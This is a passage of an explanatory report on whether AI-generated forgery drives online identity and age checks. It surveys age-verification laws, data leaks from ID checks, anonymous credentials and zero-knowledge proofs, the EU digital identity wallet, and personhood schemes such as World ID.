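| UK digital ID (dropped) | Illegal working, easier services | Later, as a minor one | Yes, identity cards came in 2006 | No |
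| India's Aadhaar | Welfare delivery | No | Yes, from 2010 | Yes, after fraudsters copied fingerprints |

Britain's digital ID scheme is the best documented case. The UK government's launch announcement, *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, said the scheme would stop people from working illegally and make public services easier to use. It promised to "crack down on forged documents" but didn't mention AI. An accompanying explainer, the UK government's *Digital ID scheme* (2025), added reducing identity fraud as a reason, again without mentioning AI. It argued that people would hand over fewer personal details.

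AI came up six months later, in the Cabinet Office's public consultation *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026). The opening chapters describe problems with paperwork, disjointed services, people without documents, and organisations that keep too many copies of passports. They also mention fraudsters with fake or stolen licences and the 118,000 identity fraud cases that organisations reported to the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2025. The warning that AI can produce convincing fake identities and automate impersonation comes only in a late chapter on fraud, much of which is about how criminals might attack the digital ID itself. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that it couldn't yet quantify the scheme's effect on identity fraud.

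Rossi (2026), who runs the fraud-prevention firm National Hunter, wrote in *The progress and promise of the UK digital ID* that synthetic identities and AI-driven impersonation showed why the government had needed to speed up. But ministers had announced the digital ID scheme without naming either. The National Audit Office traces the need for a reusable way to prove identity to the mid-1990s, when British public services started moving online. An earlier government had introduced identity cards, which its successor abolished in 2011.

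The timing of the scheme's end is also evidence against forgery as its cause. By July 2026 image generators were better than ever, yet the new government decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. If forgery had been driving the scheme, the government would have found it harder to end.

Forgery has led to tighter rules in a few cases. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, make companies that offer face-swapping, voice-cloning and similar tools verify their users' identities. This is a direct link from AI forgery to identity checks, though the checks cover only people who use the tools, not everyone who might see the results. NIST's revised standard also added controls against deepfakes. India's authority began testing in 2023 whether a fingerprint came from a live finger, after thieves used copied prints to empty bank accounts, but those copies did not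 involve AI.

### The rival causes

Child safety explains the age checks much better than forgery does, and it has motivated such checks for decades. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law that pushed commercial websites to check ages before showing sexual material, but the courts blocked it. Britain passed a law requiring age checks for online pornography in 2017 and dropped the plan two years later after delays and privacy concerns. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) describes the coming ban as "new rules to protect children online".

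These laws are succeeding now partly because voters' opinion of social media has soured and the US Supreme Court has become more willing to accept age checks. Technology probably helped too. In 1998 a website could do little more than ask for a credit card, but today a user can photograph a passport with a phone, or software can guess an age from a selfie in seconds. That software uses machine learning, so AI may have done more for age checks by making them easier than by making forgery easier. AI also gives regulators new worries about children, such as chatbots, which can lead to age limits without any forgery.

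The sponsors of the British digital ID said openly that they wanted it for immigration control. The 2026 consultation proposed that employers accept only evidence they could check digitally, meaning the new ID, an electronic visa or a passport with a chip. Forged paper documents were part of the argument for this, but people were selling them before image generators existed.

Much everyday identity checking comes from money laundering law, which is why banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The UK government's *Digital Identity Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 5,658 people, 77% of whom had used a digital identity service. The most common purposes were insurance, credit applications and opening a bank account, at 40% each, ahead of property and right-to-work checks.

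Benefit fraud matters most in countries that pay welfare through an identity number. The British government, promoting its own scheme, repeated an estimate that Aadhaar saves India about $10 billion a year in welfare fraud and leakage. That estimate is uncertain because it's hard to separate real savings from payments that eligible people lost. In the United States, criminals used stolen identities to take large sums in unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many states responded in 2020 and 2021 by requiring applicants to take selfies, before convincing AI faces were easy to make.

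State control of speech is the hardest cause to test, because no government gives it as a reason. Chinese officials say the network identity protects people's data from companies, but the scheme fits a long effort to know who is speaking. China began requiring microbloggers to register under their real names in about 2012, and its 2017 Cybersecurity Law extended the requirement to most online services. South Korea had tried a real-name rule even earlier. In democracies, people more often worry that one government might build an age check to protect children and a later one might use it to trace critics.

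### How the checks create their own forgers

Forgery plays a larger part once the checks exist. An age law creates millions of selfie and document checks in places that had none. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body with an interest in reporting high numbers, counted five million extra checks a day in Britain soon after July 2025. Most people facing those checks had never had a reason to fool one.

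Within days of the British rules taking effect, users of Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, were getting past its face check by pointing the camera at a video game character that could turn its head and open its mouth on command. This wasn't a deepfake in the usual sense, but an AI face swap would have worked too.

From there a ratchet is easy to imagine:

1. A law makes platforms check ages, and they choose the cheapest method, such as a face estimate.
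2. Teenagers beat it with a borrowed face, a game character or a face swap.
3. Newspapers report the failure, and politicians ask for something stronger.
4. The platforms ask more people for documents, which forgers then copy or alter.

The evidence so far supports the third step, that rules tighten after checks fail, better than the second, that forgery makes them fail. Australia's ban failed to keep many teenagers off social media mostly because platforms took their word for their age. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) attributes the result to weak age verification, and no sign has emerged that many children needed a forgery to get in. Britain then set a stricter standard than Australia's, according to VPNLab. If platforms start checking properly, teenagers will try forgery next, which could then lead to still tighter rules.

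The number of identity documents people submit could grow quickly even without forgery. If 30 million British account holders had to show they are over 16, and software estimating age from faces was unsure about one in ten, three million would then send in a photo ID. These figures are hypothetical, and platforms may exempt many adults based on the age of their accounts. But somebody has to receive the documents and decide when to delete them.

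### What became of the documents

In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers had got into a customer service provider it used, and that photographs of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users might have leaked. Many of these users had sent in their documents to appeal a decision about their age. The hackers claimed to have far more. Discord called this an attempt to extort money and refused to pay. The provider, 5CA, denied that hackers had broken into its own systems.

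The leak came from the appeals process, which exists because face-based age estimates can be wrong. Even if a platform's age-check vendor deletes every selfie immediately, as promised, the documents of people whose age the software misjudged can remain in a support desk's inbox.

Tea, an American app on which women warned each other about men they had dated, had a similar failure in July 2025. It had asked new users for a selfie, and at one time for an ID, to confirm that they were women. About 13,000 of those images leaked from an old storage system, and strangers shared them on an anonymous message board. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an Israeli firm that verifies identities for large platforms, had left login details that gave access to people's documents exposed for more than a year. The firm said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

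State systems leak as well. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) cites reports that sellers offered Aadhaar records, including photographs, online for less than £7. These reports and the theft from IDScan are reason enough to expect leaks when documents are collected, though they don't show how often leaks happen per document collected.

A dispute about the verification firm Persona concerns how personal data is used, not whether it was stolen. In February 2026, security researchers alleged that about 2,500 files of Persona's code were publicly accessible on a server meant for US government work. They said the code showed that the software could run 269 checks on a person, compare a selfie with watchlist photos, search for unfavourable news coverage and prepare reports of suspicious activity for the US Treasury. Discord had tried Persona with some British users, and Reddit had chosen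 it for its British age checks, so readers wondered whether they had been screened in these ways when they proved their age.

Persona disputed this, saying that the files were code visitors' browsers download anyway, that no personal data had leaked, and that it had no current contracts with federal agencies. Discord said its trial was over, and Persona said it had deleted the data.

These remain allegations, and the reply is consistent with part of what the researchers described. Banks have to screen customers against sanctions lists and report suspicious payments, so a firm that serves banks will have software for this. The existence of code for a check also isn't evidence that the firm ran that check on people proving their age. The episode does show that one company may sell light checks to a chat service and heavy ones to a bank, and that a user who holds up a passport can't tell which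 kind is running.

### How much forgery adds

If image generators had stopped improving in 2022, nearly every row of the table would probably look the same. Australia and Britain would still have wanted children off social media, American states would still have passed laws against pornography sites, and China would still have built its network identity. Forgery started none of the eight measures. It did start the identity rule for deepfake tools, but that rule is narrow.

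AI forgery has probably sped up the adoption of government identity checks a little, mostly by giving officials another reason to prefer chips and signed credentials to photographs of paper documents. Some of these changes favour privacy. The British digital ID would have let a person prove they were over 18 without showing a birth date, and EU countries must offer their citizens phone wallets with similar features by the end of 2026.

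Governments have rarely used forgery to justify identity checks, but that may become more common. In the British case, it was a late and minor argument for a scheme that failed, though firms that sell checks were already giving it more weight. Laws take years to write, and those now in force reflect the worries of 2022 or earlier. A clear sign of change would be a regulator removing a method from its list because generated faces had defeated it. Ofcom still accepted facial age estimation in October 2026.

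Governments are now extending identity checks beyond banks, which is the fourth step in the claim that AI forgery leads to surveillance. Their reasons mostly have nothing to do with AI, but the spread still matters for the claim because checks introduced to protect children could later be used against forgers.

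## How to prove personhood without revealing identity

Designs that could let a forum count people without naming them began with David Chaum's *Security Without Identification* (1985), which described people using a different pseudonym with each organisation so that the organisations couldn't combine their records. In *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, Slamanig (2025) traces the idea from Chaum to the first practical designs, by Brands and by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, around 2000, but notes that industry largely ignored them. If credentials based on these designs worked and were easy to get, verifiers that stopped trusting pictures would have less reason to turn to records and profiles.

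### From a signature to an anonymous credential

An issuer checks a person once and gives them a credential signed with a secret key, as governments do for passport chips. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose an issuer gives Amina a signed file that states "the holder is a real person". She could show it to a forum, which could check the signature. But the signature is a long string that appears on no other file, so it works like a serial number. If she showed the file to two websites, they could compare records and find the same string, and the issuer could look up whose it was.

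An anonymous credential removes the serial number. Amina's phone creates a random secret, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. Chaum compared this to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, where the signature goes through to a slip inside that the signer never reads. From then on, Amina's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold a secret that this issuer has signed," and the phone proves it without showing the secret or the signature.

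An example with small numbers shows how you can prove that you know a number without showing it. All the results are remainders after division by 23. Amina's secret is 7, and she publishes 13, the remainder of 2⁷.

1. She picks a random number, 5, and sends the website the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
2. The website replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. She calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4. (She divides by 11 here because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
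4. The website checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 16.

The website learns nothing new about the 7 from the answer 4, because the random 5 masks it. An impostor who doesn't know the secret can pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which here has a one in 11 chance of working. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits, which makes guessing practically impossible. The method also requires that nobody can work back from 13 to 7. That is easy with numbers this small, but no published method for ordinary computers can do it with numbers as large as those in real systems.

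The proof behind a credential is more elaborate, because the published 13 would identify Amina. She proves that she knows both a secret and the issuer's signature on it, without revealing either.

### One person, two services

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one, and it must be impossible to trace holders or link their activity at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool all their information. Cryptography can deliver the second requirement but can't guarantee the first, which depends on how the issuer enrols people, for instance through tax records or iris scans.

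A service-specific pseudonym lets a forum notice Amina's second account without identifying her. It is a code that is fixed for one person at one service and unconnected to their codes at other services. Amina's phone calculates it as n = H(secret, service), where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the input.

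| What Amina does | What her phone hashes | Code that the service sees (invented and shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Joins a forum | Her secret and "forum.example" | 7c1e |
| Opens an account at a ticket shop | Her secret and "tickets.example" | e04b |
| Tries to join the forum again | Her secret and "forum.example" | 7c1e |

The forum finds the code 7c1e on its list and refuses the second account. If it has banned her, she can't get around the ban by opening a new account. Her phone must also prove, in zero knowledge, that it calculated the code from the secret the issuer signed. Otherwise she could send a new random code each time.

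If the forum and the ticket shop compare lists, they find 7c1e on one and e04b on the other. To learn that these belong to the same person, they would need her secret, which is far too long to guess. The issuer can't help them because it signed the secret without seeing it. The scheme would not work with a tax number in place of the secret, because there are at most a billion American Social Security numbers, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes and identify every member of the forum.

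The scheme has limits, some of which come from outside the cryptography:

- **Several issuers.** The limit is one credential per issuer, so a forum that accepts five issuers may get five accounts from one person.
- **Lost phones.** If Amina loses her secret and the issuer signs a new one, she gets new codes and escapes any ban. Slamanig writes that researchers rarely discuss recovery, although people will certainly lose phones.
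- **Small crowds.** Unlinkability, the property that separate uses of a credential cannot be traced to the same person, hides Amina only among people who could have revealed the same facts. If she also proves that she lives in a village of 300 people, she has little cover.
- **Other traces.** Slamanig's account assumes that people hide their internet addresses in some other way. Two websites that record device fingerprints could still match Amina's browser, whatever codes she sends.

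The last point matters most for surveillance because a personhood credential lets a website stop profiling its visitors but doesn't require it to.

### The European wallet's simpler design

The European Union is building a less private system on a much larger scale. A regulation in force since May 2024 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an optional phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and diplomas.

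The wallet lets people reveal one fact at a time. Before a government office signs Amina's file, it adds a random string, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the two together. It then signs the list of hashes with ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. To buy wine online, Amina sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the salt for that fact. The shop hashes the fact with its salt and finds the result on the list, which shows that the office vouched for it. Her other facts stay hidden. Without salts, the shop could find her birth date by hashing every date in a century, fewer than 40,000 in all, and looking for a match on the list.

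The signature and the hashes would be the same at every shop, so they would again act as a serial number. The European Commission's technical design therefore recommends single-use copies. The office issues the same document many times, each copy with new salts, a new signature and a new key in the phone's secure chip, so two shops receive strings that have nothing in common. According to slides from HPI, a computer science institute in Germany, this burdens issuers, which must manage all the copies, and wallets, which must manage all the keys.

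Single-use copies also hide whether several accounts belong to the same person, which many websites need to know. A forum that receives "over 18: yes" with fresh strings each time can't tell whether one adult has opened fifty accounts unless it asks for a detail that identifies her. According to *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (Sitouah and Bruschi, 2026), legally recognised authentication with the wallet rests mainly on government-issued identity data, and other identifiers have no formal standing. So the wallet can replace a passport photograph at a bank, but it isn't a personhood credential.

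### How an issuer and a verifier can trace a holder

Suppose the office gives Amina 30 copies of her proof of age and records the signature on each beside her name. She uses one at a pornography site. If the site sends that signature to the office, the office can look up who she is, and her phone would show nothing unusual. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) describes this weakness in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*. Any unique value can identify her in this way, whether it is a salt, a hash, a key or a signature, and it can leak indirectly, for example when a website checks whether a credential is still valid.

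A state that runs the issuer could also demand a website's logs and identify past visitors, if the issuer and the website had both kept the strings. This is one way a later government might use age checks to trace its critics.

*Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) reports that the Commission's designers acknowledge in version 3.0 of the design that salted hashes can't fully prevent such tracing, and rely on organisational measures and audits to deter it. The regulation goes further and requires the wallet to enable techniques that "ensure unlinkability".

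The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works objects to this reliance on rules, arguing in *EU digital identity* that a system protects rights only when its architecture makes abuse impossible. The Commission could reply that an issuer that kept such a list would break the law and might get caught. That is some protection, but a copied list is easy to hide from an auditor, and a later parliament can change the law. Proofs that contain nothing to match against a list would protect people even then.

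### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

With a zero-knowledge proof, the wine shop would receive only evidence that Amina's wallet holds a validly signed document containing "over 18: yes". It would see no signature, hash or key, so the issuer would have nothing to look up. Amina could use one copy of the document for any number of visits. *The impact of zero-knowledge proofs on data minimisation compliance* (Podda, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that such proofs can deal with the identifying values in the wallet's documents.

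| | One signed file | EU wallet, single-use copies | Anonymous credential with pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two websites link her visits? | Yes | No | No |
| Can an issuer and a website trace her? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a website spot a second account? | Yes | Only by asking for identifying details | Yes |
| Does it work with today's phone chips? | Yes | Yes | Only with newer proof methods |

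In 2024 a group of cryptographers that included Slamanig recommended anonymous credentials to the Commission. They favoured BBS, a signature method that suits such proofs. But a phone's secure chip has to take part in every proof, using a key that can't leave the chip, because otherwise Amina could copy her credential onto a thousand phones. These chips support only a few standard signature methods, and BBS needs a different kind of elliptic curve. According to another set of slides from HPI, researchers solved this problem in 2010 and had a standard for the solution by 2013. Phone makers never built it in, and they can't add it to phones they have already sold.

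A newer method works with the old chips. The phone makes its usual ECDSA signature, and software then proves in zero knowledge that both this signature and the issuer's are valid. Google and Microsoft researchers published versions in 2024. Google's researchers, quoted in a mailing-list message from Hamilton, say they designed theirs for the mobile driving licence format, one of the two that the European wallet uses. The EU's specification for a separate age-checking app, *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Age Verification Solution*, compares the Google and Microsoft methods with three variants of BBS and requires any scheme to work with ordinary ECDSA keys. It adds that Google has reportedly put its method into Google Wallet and that the dating app Bumble will use it.

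Related techniques already run at scale for narrow purposes. The messaging app Signal uses anonymous credentials for private groups, and Yivi, a Dutch identity app, lets users prove facts about themselves with them. Security chips in most modern computers can prove that they are genuine without identifying the machine. The cryptography works in practice, but none of these systems gives each person in a country exactly one credential.

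Zero-knowledge proofs are of little use where the verifier must know the person's name, as a bank must. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, the Spanish authority AEPD therefore asks the designers to separate the uses that require identification from those that don't.

### Where the wallet stands in December 2026

Member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) found in mid-September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. At the end of October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a wallet vendor's tracker, still showed three in production, with eight public and 22 closed pilots across 37 jurisdictions.

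Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would be on time. The Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets, so he may not have counted wallets that are already running.

The wallets don't yet work together reliably either. In April 2026 trials reported in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, participants' systems worked with one another in 74% of 570 tests, but with the Commission's reference software in only 44% of 101. In Euronews's *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups said that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

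A European website that wants a better check than a photographed passport has few options this month, because it can't assume that its visitors have a wallet and almost none of them have a personhood credential. A company that now signs a multi-year contract with a data broker or a behavioural profiling service may not reconsider until well after the wallets arrive.

### Two people who pass as one

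Rufini and Visconti found a flaw that follows from the single-use copies. Suppose an employer asks Alice for an identity card and a university degree. She has no degree, but her friend Bob does. They can use a program that sends her card and his degree, after getting each phone to sign the employer's random challenge. Both signatures are genuine, and because every copy of every document has its own unrelated key, the employer can't tell from the reply that two phones were used.

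In a test with two Samsung phones and sample documents, the Commission's reference software accepted the pair as one person. Over Wi-Fi, the whole exchange took a median of 182 milliseconds. An honest reply with a single document took up to 139 milliseconds, so an employer couldn't detect the deception by timing it. An employer who asked for the name on both documents would notice, but many verifiers won't ask, because the wallet is partly meant to let them check people without needing names.

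Using the same key for all of Alice's documents would stop the attack, but it would also let verifiers link her visits again. Rufini and Visconti instead propose an extra credential, in which an issuer certifies that one secure chip created a certain set of keys. Alice's wallet then reveals only the keys it is using. The verifier has to check one more signature, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The fix needs a trustworthy issuer and a wallet provider that confirms the keys share a chip. The researchers simulated the chips' part in software. Issuers and verifiers could still trace people by working together.

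Pooling harms checks on qualifications more than checks on personhood, because it combines real people's credentials and doesn't invent new people. But it shows that a phone can sign on demand for someone elsewhere, so a person could lend out a personhood credential the same way.

### Websites that ask for too much

Cryptography limits what a website learns from an answer, but the website can still ask for more than it needs. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond by showing 1,002 participants a simulated browser in which a website requested a digital document. About 20% gave news websites their official ID. About 34% gave an online shop a credential that confirms a bank account, thinking they could pay with it. About 31% let LinkedIn have their medical records, although almost nobody in a separate survey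 of 1,035 people said they would.

A message showing what experts recommended cut the rate of mistakes from about 15% to 7%. It had no effect when expert recommendations were almost evenly split. The researchers decided which requests counted as unjustified, then compared their judgements with a survey of 27 experts.

The simulation may overstate the problem because participants risked none of their own documents, got no explanation for most requests, and had to share a whole document or nothing, whereas the real wallet can release one fact at a time. But people acted differently in the browser than they said they would in the survey, which is a reason to take the results seriously.

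European rules offer a partial defence. Each website must register the facts it intends to request, and the wallet blocks requests for any others. Zingg and colleagues doubt that anyone can check the registrations of what may be hundreds of thousands of websites, so a careless site could register more facts than it needs.

The wallet could therefore make identity checks more common as well as more private. A news site that demanded a photograph of a passport today would lose most of its readers, but one that asked for a single tap would lose far fewer. Checks could spread for this reason even if forgery stopped improving.

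### Can AI break the cryptography?

Adler and colleagues' 2024 proposal depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. That cryptography relied on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that neither people nor AI systems knew how to solve efficiently.

This assumption has looked less secure since 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

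The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies' statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are among the weak methods. It also notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

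The public therefore can't tell whether the findings affect personhood credentials. Both ECDSA, which the European wallet uses, and BBS depend on elliptic curves. If the weaknesses lie elsewhere, the credentials are as secure as before. Even if they concern elliptic curves, they may only somewhat reduce the computation an attack needs and leave it far from feasible. A criminal with a public AI model can't use a method that two companies are withholding, although other laboratories may discover it independently.

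The worst case is a practical way to work out an issuer's secret key from its public key, like getting from 13 back to 7 in the earlier example but with full-size numbers. A forger could then sign credentials for any number of invented people, and every one would pass. He could also forge the wallet's documents and the signed data on many passport chips, which were assumed to be almost impossible to fake in the earlier bank example. Issuers could replace the credentials in an app fairly quickly, but people keep passports for up to ten years.

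Holders' past visits would be safer than the issuer's key. Slamanig explains that even unlimited computing power couldn't connect an old BBS proof to the person who made it. Pseudonyms are more exposed because many designs calculate them with arithmetic like that in the toy example, so that the accompanying proof takes less computation than it would with an ordinary hash. Someone who could reverse that arithmetic could recover Amina's secret from her forum code and calculate her code at every other service. A pseudonym from a hash function would stay private as long as the hash function remained secure.

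The less private design will be easier to move to post-quantum cryptography. Salted hashes work with any signature, so the European wallet could switch to ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, once phones' secure chips support it. Each signature on a single-use copy would grow from 64 bytes to about 2,400.

Anonymous credentials have no post-quantum standard. In early 2025 Slamanig listed several designs based on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind ML-DSA, along with trial software from IBM and an EU research project. He judged that researchers hadn't yet studied the designs' security and efficiency enough. AI is now being used to study this mathematics too. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography, which it says are unrelated to the December weaknesses.

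Slamanig considers the move to post-quantum cryptography less urgent for credentials than for encryption. An attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption, but can't forge a login that has already taken place. Slamanig still advises designers to make the cryptography replaceable from the start, since identity systems stay in use for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Most European wallets will probably launch in the same months with ECDSA signatures, which are not post-quantum.

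## Who issues proofs of personhood, and how they fail

Amina's phone can prove that an issuer signed her secret, but not that the issuer was careful. If she had enrolled twice under different names, both credentials would carry genuine signatures and every website would accept them. Someone has to check that each person enrols only once. Adler and colleagues suggest that several kinds of issuer could make this check side by side, some using government ID, some biometrics and some social connections. An older proposal relies on people turning up in person at the same moment.

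### Four ways to enrol each person once

| Method | What the issuer collects | What should stop a second enrolment | Deployed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Name, birth date, document number, usually a photograph | The state's register has one entry per person | Estonia's digital ID, in a country of about 1.4 million people |
| Biometrics | Irises, fingerprints or a face | Software compares each newcomer with everyone enrolled | Aadhaar, more than a billion people; World ID, more than 18 million |
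| Vouching | Social connections, or a video and a sponsor | Members challenge suspicious entries, or software studies who knows whom | Proof of Humanity, thousands of people |
| Simultaneous gatherings | Attendance | Nobody can be in two places at once | Encointer, a few local communities |

A government is the most obvious issuer because it already keeps a register of people. Adler and colleagues propose that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. But mistakes in the register would carry over to the credentials. A fraudster who had built a synthetic identity around a child's Social Security number might get a credential for the invented person, and someone with two nationalities could get one from each country. A state could also invent citizens to run propaganda accounts, and outsiders would have no way to count them. Estonia's ID card doesn't currently qualify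 as a personhood credential because it doesn't hide which holder is using it.

Biometric issuers can work without a register of citizens, but they need far more sensitive data. The method fails if the scanner accepts a fake eye or finger, or if the software doesn't recognise someone who has already enrolled.

Some systems rely on vouching and need no scanner. To join Proof of Humanity, a register on the Ethereum blockchain, a newcomer uploads a video, pays a deposit and finds a member to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge the entry, and a paid online jury settles the dispute. In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) call this quite invasive because the videos show people's faces and are public. Another project, BrightID, asks people to connect with those they know, and its software looks for fakes among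 accounts with few links to the rest of the network. Real people who know few others on BrightID look much the same, and one reviewer complained that it was hard to make enough connections.

Douceur's result about networks of computers applies to vouching too, since a large enough group of fakes can vouch for more fakes. A person with two separate circles of friends could also join once through each. Generated video makes Proof of Humanity easier to cheat, because the jury has only a recording to judge.

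Computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008. People go to any of several halls, the organisers close all the doors at the same time, and each person receives one token on the way out. Nobody has to give a name. The tokens expire, so people come back for the next party. Encointer, a Swiss project, uses a variant in which small groups meet at the same time in different places and confirm one another's presence.

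AI can't attend a party, but a dishonest organiser could hand out tokens for people who never came, so each hall needs witnesses from elsewhere. An attacker could also pay people to attend and give up their tokens. At $10 each, 10,000 people would cost $100,000, and the attacker would have to pay again each time the tokens expired. Honest people would also have to attend again each time, which is probably the main reason these schemes have stayed small.

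Idena, a blockchain project, moved the idea online. Its members all solve puzzles at the same moment, arranging pictures into a story that makes sense. Members don't have to travel, but the system works only if software can't solve the puzzles, and software has become good at them.

### How World ID looks for duplicates

World ID is the largest system built specifically to prove personhood. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, conceived it with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. To get the full credential, a person visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their eyes.

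Software then turns each iris into a code. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes the usual method, which John Daugman pioneered in the early 1990s. The software finds the iris in the picture, straightens the ring into a rectangle and measures its texture with mathematical filters. Each measurement becomes a one or a zero, and a second string, called a mask, marks places that an eyelid or reflection covered. To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of unmasked bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from two pictures of the same eye differ in far fewer.

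Searching for duplicates among everyone enrolled requires much greater accuracy than matching a selfie to a passport. NIST allows a selfie check to make one false match in 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, a newcomer to World ID would falsely match about 1,800 of the 18 million people already enrolled. To turn away fewer than one honest newcomer in 100, the system must make fewer than one false match in 1.8 billion comparisons. Karakosta and colleagues report that an iris code can hold more than 200 bits of information, enough to tell apart more than 8 billion people, which is why World chose irises over faces or fingerprints.

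Keeping the collected iris codes in one place is dangerous because people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. Researchers have also shown that a stolen code could help someone create a fake iris image. World therefore splits each code among several computers, which compare codes without putting them back together.

For example, suppose three parties each hold one piece of the number 7. The pieces are 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, and only the last digit of a sum counts. Their pieces of the number 5 are 8, 1 and 6. Each party adds its two pieces and announces the last digit, giving 2, 0 and 0. These add up to 2, the last digit of 7 + 5, yet no party has seen the 7 or the 5. Comparing iris codes also takes multiplication, for which the parties have to exchange messages.

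Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a statement that three organisations, not including World or Tools for Humanity, run the comparison. Contracts and technical controls forbid them to share their pieces. The design assumes that most of the parties are honest, so two of the three could defeat it by working together. Searching fully encrypted codes on a single computer would remove this weakness, but Karakosta and colleagues found that each comparison took about 120,000 times as much computation.

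A duplicate can get in even when the search for earlier entries works correctly. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a person who opens two enrolment sessions at once. Neither search finds an earlier entry, so if both sessions finish, the person has two credentials. The paper proposes rejecting any search result if the register has changed since the search. World may already do this, but Wang, Wu and Zhang couldn't tell from its published protocol.

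They also tested how often people could enrol again by changing their appearance, and the search of a face database missed them in 1.8% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, so an issuer has to limit attempts. The figure doesn't apply to World, which scans irises, because they are harder to alter than faces, but World has no comparable public test of people trying to cheat.

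### Checking that the holder hasn't changed

A scan at enrolment doesn't show who is holding the phone a year later. In *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, an August 2026 letter to US financial regulators, World Foundation, the nonprofit behind World, distinguished "human presence", meaning that a live person is taking part, from "human continuity", meaning that it is the same person as before. It acknowledged that people may steal, transfer or share credentials, and that having a credential doesn't prove who is using it.

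World's existing Face Auth takes a selfie and compares it on the phone with the person's earlier image. Wang, Wu and Zhang describe a different design in two of World's draft specifications, WIP-201 and WIP-202. The images go to an enclave, a sealed part of a cloud computer that should keep even its operator from looking inside, and software there compares the faces. A zero-knowledge proof ties the result to the person's credential and to the random challenge for that visit, so nobody can reuse an old result.

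The website doesn't receive the image of the face, but the image leaves the phone, and keeping it secret depends on the enclave. Karakosta and colleagues warn that enclaves require trust in hardware makers and their updates, and that attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside. Wang, Wu and Zhang propose having the person's own phone or computer prove the match, which took about two seconds in their prototype. This still requires a certified camera, because the proof would be worthless if someone could feed the software a fabricated face.

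### How many people have it, and what for

World Foundation (2026) said in July that more than 39 million people had joined its network and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. The 18 million figure is the relevant one for personhood, because people must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

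World's growth seems to have slowed sharply. Biometric Update's *World raises 135m to support expansion* gave a total of 12.5 million verified people in May 2025. By late September the total was 16.9 million, according to Eightco (2025), a company that had invested heavily in World's cryptocurrency and reported a goal of 100 million within a year. Over the next ten months it rose by between one and two million. People don't use the credentials often either. World had counted more than 450 million proofs in total by April 2026 and more than 475 million by July, an increase of less than one proof per verified person every two months.

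World has responded by looking for businesses that will ask for the credential. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify among its partners. In its April announcement, World said Tinder users who had been scanned by an Orb would get a badge and five free boosts for their profile, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars would reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified people.

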